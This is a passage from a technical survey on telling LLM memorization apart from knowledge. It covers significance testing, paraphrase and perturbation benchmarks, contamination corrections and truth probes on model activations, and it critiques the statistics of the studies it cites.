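The numbers in parentheses count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four heads, and the factor of 2 adds the equally uneven splits in the other direction. A drop of 8 points is therefore not significant at the usual 0.05 level. A common approximation to the test gives 0.046 on the same data, which is significant, so evaluators should choose which version to use before seeing the results.

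With 1,000 items and the same rates, the split is 120 to 40, and p falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimated drop is still 8 points, but its 95% confidence interval is now roughly 5.6 to 10.4. Even 200 items would have given a p of 0.007.

Comparing the scores item by item makes the test more sensitive. If the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would have been 6.0 points instead of 3.9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for this reason, and separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise from the choice of questions. Repeating the prompts measures the first kind of noise, and adding questions reduces the second.

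McNemar's test only detects a change in average accuracy. If eight answers had changed from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, accuracy would have stayed at 80% and p would have been 1, although 16 verdicts had changed. The evaluator needs the repeated runs to interpret those 16 changes. If repeating the original wording changes 10 verdicts in 100, most of the 16 would probably have happened without any rewording.

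Five rewordings of each of 100 questions still count as 100 items, because a model that doesn't know a fact will tend to miss every rewording of the question about it. The evaluator can average the results within each item before comparing scores, or calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole items, as Thakur and colleagues did.

### Three large comparisons

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, leaving the answer options and their order unchanged. On average, models gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 did worse, one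 did better and five stayed within the normal range for the reworded tests. Average accuracy was about 59% on the originals and 54% on the paraphrases, although these averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

The team's evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning is weak. They point out that models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, but adding paraphrases can never lower that count, and paraphrases that changed the meaning would raise it too.

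In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), Kostić, Fallon and colleagues tested changes in vocabulary and sentence structure separately. They used Llama 3.3 70B to make two versions of each test, one with words replaced by synonyms and one with sentences rearranged, for instance from active to passive. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered average MMLU accuracy by 7.72 points and rearrangement lowered it by 1.64. The drop from synonyms was significant by McNemar's test for 22 of the 23 models. The differences were smaller on SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, and on AMEGA, a test of clinical advice.

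Some of the synonyms were wrong, though. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of psychological theories, so replacing the words in them damages the question. Such replacements also change what the test measures, because Kostić and colleagues reworded the options as well as the questions.

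Questions damaged by rewording would also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU. A model loses a point on a damaged question only if it could answer the original. All 18 models that had scored above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, while Llama 3.2 1B, which started near chance, lost 0.9. Similar losses across models from different developers would be expected if the questions were faulty, though widely shared memorization of MMLU could produce the same pattern.

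*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models: typos, extra characters around the prompt, irrelevant context such as a persona, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. Its October 2026 revision reports average score drops of up to about 21%. Janeiro and colleagues, who cite an earlier version, give 12%. The largest average drop in the revision's main results was 21.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with extra characters such as quotation marks around the prompts.

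Paraphrasing lowered scores less than word-level changes such as typos, which lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. With paraphrased questions, the six open models fell by at most 1.2 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 and GPT-5 by 5.7. These figures are for whichever of three kinds of paraphrase lowered the score most. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with paraphrases, or that GPT-4o's standardized language may make the questions easier.

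### Why the rankings sometimes change

The studies appear to disagree about whether rewording changes the order of models:

| Study | Models ranked | Change to the test | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | 34 | Paraphrased questions | Kendall's τ above 0.9 on all six benchmarks |
| Kostić and colleagues | 23 | Synonyms | τ = 0.98 on MMLU, 0.93 on SQuAD, 0.89 on AMEGA |
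| Kostić and colleagues | 23 | Rearranged sentences | τ = 0.99 on MMLU, 0.87 on SQuAD, 0.87 on AMEGA |
| Romanou and colleagues | 6 | One change at a time, including typos and padding | Some change of order in 63% of cases |

Much of the disagreement comes from the way they measure change. Kendall's τ compares every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

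Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, so τ can be 0.9 even if 28 of those pairs have switched order. Romanou and colleagues would count a single switch as a changed ranking.

The gaps between models' scores also differ across the studies. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and a drop of a few points can't reorder two models that are 30 points apart. Several of the models that Kostić and colleagues tested on SQuAD scored within a point of each other, so small differences in how far their scores dropped were enough to reorder them. AMEGA has only 135 questions, so chance has more effect on its results.

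Even a large drop in scores leaves the ranking unchanged if every model loses the same amount. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores a lot, but fairly evenly across models. The padding in *Brittlebench* had a less even effect, lowering Qwen-8b's score by 16.5 points and the smaller Qwen-4b's by 7.2. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the switches in ranking they found may be ordinary variation between runs.

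Xiao and Cheng (2026) argue in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that if all models have memorized a test to a similar degree, their scores are too high but their order is right. For 47 public models on four benchmarks, the rankings from original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997. An added model, deliberately trained on the questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell 17 places when it was scored on the reworded version. A paraphrase test can therefore show that a ranking holds up without showing that the scores are right.

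### Other names for the same thing

Another way to reword a question is to use a different name for the same person, place or organization. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. Their test, RedirectQA, uses Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send readers from an alternative name, such as "NYT", to the main article, "The New York Times". They asked about each of 14,672 facts using the article's title and one or more redirect names, keeping the rest of the question the same.

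All 13 models answered some questions correctly with one form of a name but incorrectly with another. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Conversely, it got José García Castro's sport wrong but answered correctly when the question called him Pepillo II. Aliases and abbreviations, especially initials, did the most harm, and differences in punctuation or accents did the least.

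The researchers then counted names in the training data of ten models. When a question used a person's standard name, accuracy rose with how often the data mentioned that person under any name, and the frequency of the standard name added almost nothing. When a question used an alternative name, accuracy was usually related to both the person's total mentions and the frequency of that name. The correlations were small, but they suggest that what a model learns about a person under one name partly carries over to the others.

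A model may answer a question about Jack Back incorrectly because it doesn't know that he is David Guetta, even if it can recall what David Guetta does. Pythia-12B did only modestly better than chance when asked whether two names referred to the same entity. The evaluator can ask this about each pair of names and set aside the items where the model answers incorrectly.

### Taking the sentence apart

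An ordinary paraphrase often keeps phrases from the original, and these may be enough for a model to recognize it. TrinEval, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, removes the sentence altogether. It reduces a question to an entity, the attribute in question, and any necessary context. For the question about heat in a spoon, these might be:

- Entity: a metal spoon
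- Attribute: how heat reaches the handle
- Context: the spoon is standing in hot soup

A language model extracts the three parts, checks that they contain everything necessary and nothing redundant, and tries once more if they don't. If the second attempt fails, it discards the question. Otherwise, the tested model receives the three parts with the original answer options.

TrinEval changes the familiar word sequence more thoroughly than a paraphrase does and requires the evaluator to state which fact the item tests. But it suits only some questions. Of 14,006 MMLU questions, 4,343 remained when a Qwen model did the extraction and 4,645 when GPT-4o did. The answer options also keep their original wording, so a model can still recognize them or use any clues they contain.

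The researchers argue that the new format preserves the knowledge each question requires, because about 90% of the questions that a model answered correctly in either format were right in both. But Qwen got 121 questions right only in the original format and 278 only in the new one. By McNemar's test, this difference is far larger than chance would explain, so the new format was easier for Qwen. The extracting model had seen the correct answer, which may have influenced what it put in the three parts. GPT-4o got 226 questions right only in the original format and 197 only in the new one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

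Questions in TrinEval's format score lower than the originals on Min-K% Prob, a token-probability check for memorization. The TrinEval paper presents this as evidence that the format reduces memorization, but an unusual layout would lower the scores whether or not the model had memorized the original.

Xu and colleagues also report that models learned an average of 19.6% of the tested knowledge by rote, although the body of the paper gives the rote share as 20.5% and uses 19.6% for the share with "genuine capability". They counted an item as rote if it fell in the top two of five equal-width bands for memorization score and the bottom two of five for the probability of a correct answer, so different cutoffs would give a different figure. They also report strong negative correlations between memorization and capability, but they calculated these only from items in two opposite corners of the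 grid formed by the bands. Selecting items this way would produce a negative correlation in almost any data.

### How current models do

Most of these results come from small or older models. The best model in Lunardi and colleagues' comparison was a November 2024 version of Mistral Large, and Thakur and colleagues tested no models with more than 34 billion parameters. The only commercial model tested in RedirectQA was GPT-4o mini. TrinEval's main results come from three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, although Xu and colleagues later added models as large as Qwen3-32B.

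The *Brittlebench* figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are more recent, but GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its 5.7-point drop may not apply to normal use. When questions had typos, missing words or extra spaces, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

*InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) is a benchmark that uses a program to generate questions about scientific data. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored at least 14 points higher than every open model on the original templated questions, and the difference between commercial and open models remained statistically significant after paraphrasing. This fits the other evidence that rewording rarely reverses a large lead, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

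### What a drop can mean

A model can lose points on reworded questions for several reasons, and each calls for a different control:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | Repeat the original wording | Repeats change as many answers as rewordings do |
| Faulty rewording | Have experts answer both versions | Experts give different answers or reject the rewording |
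| Harder rewording | Test people, or a model that hasn't seen the benchmark | They lose about as much |
| Unfamiliar word or name | Ask about the word or name separately, or use a more common one | The model fails the separate question, or recovers with the common word |
| Scoring effect | Keep the options fixed, have the model write its answer and grade it by meaning | The drop disappears |
| Memorization | Subtract an unexposed model's drop, and test new items of the same kind | The tested model loses more than the unexposed one and also does worse on the new items |

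The scoring method is worth checking early because it is easy to rule out as the cause of a changed result. Hua and colleagues found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt templates disappeared when models wrote their answers and another model graded them. With log-likelihood scoring, rewording the answer options can change the result even if the question stays the same.

The effects of harder wording and memorization are more difficult to separate. *SPENCE* (2026), a study of benchmarks that ask models to turn questions into database queries, ranked ten paraphrases of each question by how much their grammar differed from the original. Accuracy fell considerably as the difference grew, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of contamination. But the paraphrases that differ most may also be the most awkward, so the ranking alone isn't enough to distinguish contamination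 from harder wording.

Xiao and Cheng dealt with this by subtracting the drop of a model that had not trained on the test:

corrected drop = drop of tested model − drop of clean model

On HellaSwag, clean models lost about 21 points on the reworded items. If a tested model lost 25, its corrected drop would be 4 points, the part that memorization could explain. The method was tested on versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. The corrected drop averaged 18.7 points after standard training on the test questions and −1.2 points for two models trained only on the benchmarks' legitimate training questions.

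The method depends on the reference model not having seen the test questions in training. Xiao and Cheng used the original Llama 2 models, but Xu and colleagues chose Llama 2 7B for TrinEval because earlier work had reported that its training data contained MMLU questions. If the reference model has memorized some of the same questions as the model being tested, subtracting its drop understates the tested model's memorization.

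A paraphrase test also fails when the model has trained on paraphrases. Models fine-tuned on the reworded questions had a corrected drop of −9.1 points, so they appeared less contaminated than models with no exposure. The problem showed up when their scores on the reworded questions were compared with their scores on newly written ones, a corrected difference of 33.4 points. When semantic duplicates of a benchmark are common in training data, the evaluator needs new questions as well as new wordings.

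## Changing the questions so that the right answer changes

A paraphrase test looks for answers that change when they shouldn't. An evaluator can also do the opposite and make a small edit that changes the correct answer, which is called a meaning-changing perturbation. In the spoon question, replacing "standing in hot soup" with "lying in the sun" changes the answer from conduction to radiation. The two kinds of edit should affect knowledge and memorization differently:

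| Edit | Model that knows the subject | Model that memorized the item |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | Keeps its answer, which is still right | May lose the answer, because the question no longer matches the stored text |
| Similar wording, new meaning | Gives the new right answer | May repeat the old answer, which is now wrong |

A model that answers the edited question with "evaporation" may not know how sunlight heats metal. Answering "conduction", which was correct for the original question, is stronger evidence of memorization, because the edited question has many wrong answers and memorizing the original makes only that one more likely.

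A model will sometimes give the old answer by chance. If it makes 30 errors on edited four-option questions and picks among the wrong options at random, it will pick the old answer about 10 times. Twelve times would therefore be unremarkable, but 24 would be well above chance. Chance matches are rarer when the model has to write a number instead of choosing an option. The old answer can also be a natural mistake for anyone who reads the edited question too quickly, so the best baseline is how often people, or a model that hasn't seen the original, give that answer.

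### New numbers and names from a template

Mathematics problems are easy to edit because a program can calculate the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and averaged 94.9% on the new versions, while Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Changing only the names, which leaves the answer the same, had less effect than changing the numbers.

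The researchers were concerned that Gemma's scores on the 50 tests differed by more than 12 points. Chance is enough to explain that difference. A model with an independent 79% probability of answering each of 100 questions correctly would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points between tests, and Gemma's was only 3.0.

The average drops are also uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested their significance as if the score on the 100 originals were exact, but a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in 2025 for a test that treats both scores as samples. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their own method but acknowledged that their results are not significant when both scores are treated this way. Their results table also has five pairs in which the base model and its fine-tuned version have identical scores on the new versions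 of the questions, which looks like a copying error.

A further experiment added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are slightly small. The right total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on these problems and o1-preview 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues take such failures as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. But the errors don't suggest that the models memorized the items, since 185 isn't the answer to the original problem. Some of the remarks are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a careful reader might subtract the donations too.

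### Altered conditions

A template keeps the solution method the same. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes edits that require a new method. Twelve PhD students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH twice, once so that the original method still worked and once so that it didn't. Both edits changed the answer, and a second annotator checked each one.

One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard version also gives the three an order and requires the second to sit next to both of the others, which makes it 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts, and some of its wrong answers were 1/12.

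These are the results for five of the 18 models:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Old answers among errors on hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 14 of 263 |

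Every model did worse on the hard edits, but this doesn't show that the models had memorized the originals, because the edits also made the problems harder. Huang and colleagues told the annotators to make the problems require harder skills, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also describes the hard edits as making the problems more complex. A student who had never seen the originals would probably also do worse on the hard edits than on the originals.

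### Separating memorization from difficulty

One way around this problem is to write new questions that are as difficult as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modeled on GSM8K, without help from a language model. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways:

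- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would succeed 20% of the time.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release scored about the same on both sets.

Some models, including several in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The strongest models showed little or no drop. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems in GSM1k.

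Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more on the matched questions, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its developers' training method leaked information about GSM8K's solutions without including the problems. The Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop. Matched questions therefore measure how much a published score overstates performance on similar new problems, whatever the cause. They can't detect shallow generalization that also works on the new problems.

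MATH-Perturb has another control, because 164 of its 279 problems come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath-13B got 32.3% of the original training problems right but only 7.3% after the simple edits. On the test problems, its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. If the edits had made problems harder in general, accuracy on the test problems should have fallen too, so this is good evidence that the model depended on the particular training problems. The accuracy of o1-mini, a stronger model, barely changed on the training problems, going from 93.9% to 93.3%.

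A third approach is to count how often a model answers the edited problem with the original problem's answer. This works even when the edited problem is harder, because difficulty alone is unlikely to make a model give the old answer. On the hard edits, old answers made up less than 10% of the errors for 15 of the 18 models, so most of those models' errors must have another explanation, such as difficulty.

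The count misses subtler effects of memorization, though. In one case, the original problem asked for all integer solutions and the edited version asked for the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini listed all the solutions, which was wrong but did not match the old answer. Only 15% of o1-mini's errors repeated an old answer, but after reading 20 errors, Huang and colleagues attributed 40% to memorized methods or assumptions. With so few errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

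The models in these three studies all date from 2024 or earlier. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran both rows of the two-by-two table on somewhat newer models, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used grade-school problems that a model could solve without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They then either changed one number or paraphrased the problem. These are the English results, as ranges across the three models:

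| Edit and measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One number changed: old answer repeated | 27–32% | 16–25% |
| Paraphrased: right answer kept | 70–86% | 99–100% |

The repeat rates are upper limits on memorization, because about 10% of the number changes left the right answer the same. Ten attempts also give a model more chances to produce the old number by accident. Without reasoning, the models repeated old answers more often in Swahili (37–52%) than in English, although memory of GSM8K, an English benchmark, should be strongest in English. Some repeats therefore probably come from misreading the question. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorized some problems but mostly worked out the answers.

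### None of the other answers

Questions outside mathematics are harder to edit automatically. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, IEEE Access, January 2026) used an edit that works for most multiple-choice questions. It replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right answer. A model can no longer succeed by recognizing the original answer and has to reject every other option. The accuracy of the 16 models tested fell by between 10% and 93% of its original value.

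An earlier version, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco's *None of the Others* (2025), gives the scores for each model. These are some of the English results on MMLU and on UNED-Access, a private set of Spanish university entrance questions in translation:

| Model | MMLU, original → edited | UNED-Access, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% → 60% | 60% → 54% |
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 92% → 77% |
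| GPT-4o | 84% → 58% | 85% → 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 87% → 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% → 9% | 72% → 14% |

Missing knowledge alone can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's low scores on the edited questions, since guessing among four options would give about 25%. The model must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". The researchers point out that this option is common in ordinary exams but seldom correct, so models may have learned to reject it. An evaluator could estimate this bias by also adding the option to questions where it is wrong.

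Comparing the two tests suggests that memorized items explain only a small part of the drop. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access, whose questions had never been public. The 2025 version also presents larger drops in a test's original language as a sign of memorization, but the average drop was slightly larger in translation for both tests. The 2026 summary describes the differences between languages as minimal.

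This edit also can't show a model repeating the old answer, which would be the most useful evidence, because that answer is no longer among the options. And if a question asks for the *best* explanation, removing the best one may leave another that is defensible. The researchers did not test people on the edited questions, so nobody knows how much a well-informed person's score would also drop. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, had the smallest drops on the English MMLU questions.

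### Whether memorized text fails abruptly

Some researchers try to detect memorization from how suddenly performance falls as they edit the input more heavily. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, did this with eight code models and 19 benchmarks. They paraphrased written instructions or renamed variables in code, in five steps of increasing strength. These edits keep the meaning, so they belong in the top row of the two-by-two table. The score for each item is its largest fall between neighboring steps:

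sensitivity = the maximum of (performance at step k − performance at step k + 1)

If performance goes 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.5. If it declines steadily from 0.9 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, the sensitivity is 0.1. Djiré and colleagues assume that memorized text produces a sudden drop and real understanding a gradual decline. They illustrate this with GPT-4o, whose completions of a Shakespeare poem failed abruptly while those of a recent BBC text got worse gradually.

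StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, far above its other results. This fits the assumption, because its training data included APPS. But the data also included CodeContest, another benchmark in the study, where its sensitivity did not stand out. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared items whose text was in the training data with items whose text was not, and also found no consistent difference in how much edits lowered performance.

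The assumption might fail for several reasons. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have high sensitivity because it lacks knowledge, and that a text repeated very often in training may stay recognizable despite small changes. Noise also inflates the formula's result, because each step's performance is an average of only three answers, and the largest of several noisy differences tends to be above zero even if the edits have no effect.

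These problems matter most for the study's surprising finding that sensitivity was below 0.1 on CVEFixes. Researchers had suspected that this collection of software vulnerabilities had leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that models have learned general patterns of vulnerability. But a model that called every program vulnerable would have a sensitivity of zero. CVEFixes pairs vulnerable code with its repaired version, so an evaluator could check whether the model's verdict changes when the vulnerability is fixed. The researchers left for future work any edits that change what a program does.

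### Removing part of the question

An evaluator can also delete information that the answer depends on. A careful reader should then say the question can't be answered, so a model that still gives the original answer must be getting it from somewhere else. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this by removing whole classes of words, such as nouns.

Each item in MNLI has two sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, an item might pair "The museum opened a new wing in May" with "The museum has not expanded". Without nouns, the sentences become "The opened a new in" and "The has not expanded". A model can still guess "contradiction" from the word "not".

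The researchers measured how much of a model's above-chance performance survived:

R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

OLMo 3 7B scored 88.8% on intact MNLI items and about 71% without nouns, so it kept 68% of its above-chance performance (R = 68). The models that answered without reasoning all kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned first, kept similar shares on both (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI), but the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task.

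On the new items that no model had seen, removing the nouns hurt performance less on items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues. When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not", performance fell more on the MNLI-style items. Models retained 42–59% on those and 62–74% on the others. The same model can therefore look robust or fragile depending on whether the edit removes the cue.

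Prior knowledge can also make a model look robust to edits. BioASQ asks yes/no questions about biomedical research and supplies passages containing the evidence. Without the passages, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26–51% on MNLI without the first sentence. A classifier that saw only BioASQ's questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so cues in the questions probably don't explain this. The models probably knew the biology already, so performing well after an edit doesn't prove either understanding or memorization.

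A large drop can also be misleading. When nouns were deleted from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, and its R was only 22. Correcting for its preference for that answer raised R to 49, so much of the apparent drop came from the model favoring one answer. Evaluators who delete information can reduce this ambiguity by adding "can't be determined" as an answer option and counting it as correct.

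## Looking for knowledge in the model's internal states

Nearly every test so far judges a model by its output. A model that has the right information but fails to turn it into an answer therefore scores the same as one without the information. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also look for the information in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

### How a probe works

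Probes, the simple classifiers that Allen-Zhu and Li used on their models, take activations as input. To train a probe to recognize truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer, one of the successive stages of the model's computation. They usually take the activations at or near the last token, since those at earlier tokens can't reflect the rest of the statement. The probe receives only these numbers, not the text. In a linear probe, training gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. A non-linear probe is a small neural network trained for the same task.

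Probes can sometimes find information that is missing from a model's answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half the cases, but the model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

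AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

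### Probing unfamiliar text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used probes to investigate why small changes in wording affect benchmark scores. They tested ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used True-False, a set of simple statements, and three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. For these tests, they joined each question to one of its options to make a right or wrong answer.

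The researchers then altered the text by adding one to five typos, or a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters. They also changed the word order to resemble Yoda's in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have") and machine-translated the text into French and Spanish. When they negated statements, they reversed the true and false labels to match.

To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used perplexity:

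perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(token | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10, the text has a perplexity of 10. Text that the model finds less likely has a higher perplexity. The training data of OLMo 7B is public, so the team could check this measure against it. Versions of True-False with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in the data (a correlation of −0.69).

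Besides linear and non-linear probes, the team used P(True), which doesn't need activations. They asked the model whether a statement was correct and used the probability of the answer "correct" as the score. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, and their AUCs fell as perplexity rose. With the non-linear probe, the slope was −0.43 on True-False, −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU.

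The decline also occurred on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in the ordinary test. The AUC started higher on these questions but fell more steeply, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set. Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge that depends on how closely a text resembles the training data.

The slopes are hard to compare across models and tests. The paper calls them standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and these go as low as −5.30. If they instead measure the drop in AUC per unit of perplexity, a model whose perplexity rises sharply on typos will look more robust than one that loses the same amount of AUC with a smaller rise. This could partly explain why Gemma 3 4B had one of the flattest slopes on True-False (−0.07) and Llama 3.1 70B the steepest (−1.53).

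Question length may matter too. In the breakdown of MMLU by topic, the five topics with the longest questions (professional medicine, professional law and three history exams) also have the five steepest slopes. The history exams are all among the 11 topics behind the −1.76 figure, so the kind of knowledge MMLU tests may not be the only cause of its steep decline.

Perplexity also doesn't explain every drop. Translation lowered the AUC of Llama 3.1 8B sharply on True-False without measurably raising perplexity.

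### New probes and old probes

A probe trained on ordinary text can fail on altered text for two reasons. The model's activations may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or may still separate them, but in a different pattern from the one the probe learned. To test for the loss of separation, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. A new probe can learn a new pattern, so its failure is better evidence of weakened separation than the original probe's failure.

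This evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers chose the layer that worked best on the original text and used the same layer for the altered versions. If a model needs more layers to process a misspelled statement, the separation might appear in a later layer than the one they probed.

In an earlier study, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether probes transfer to negated statements. They trained non-linear probes on LLaMA 30B and got about 82% accuracy on scientific facts. When they changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had learned something that usually accompanied truth in the training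 statements, rather than truth itself.

The new probes in Haller and colleagues' experiment did as well on negated statements as on the originals. This suggests that the activations still separated true negated statements from false ones, even though the old probes failed on them. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a similar failure in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but probes in the middle layers ranked them well. The early activations seem to depend heavily on whether a sentence contains "not". This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their probes used the last few layers of an older model.

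Tests with typos and stray punctuation are weak evidence of how probes handle ordinary rewording. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested ordinary rewording with 500 medical exam questions and four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question in four styles: a textbook, a patient, a doctor's notes and a casual internet user. Probes trained only on the textbook style lost an average of about 0.10 AUC on the other three. These probes can transfer to a new style only if the activations still separate true from false, so most of that separation must have survived the rewording.

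The same probes' scores fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on questions from an Indian medical entrance exam, so changing the exam lowered scores more than changing the style did. Mishra and colleagues infer that the probes had partly learned features of their training dataset.

### Answers a model can rank but not write

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to compare what a model can recognize internally with what it can express. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher score. This measure is like an AUC calculated within a single question. It depends on the scoring method, so the same model can have more knowledge by one method than another.

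One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
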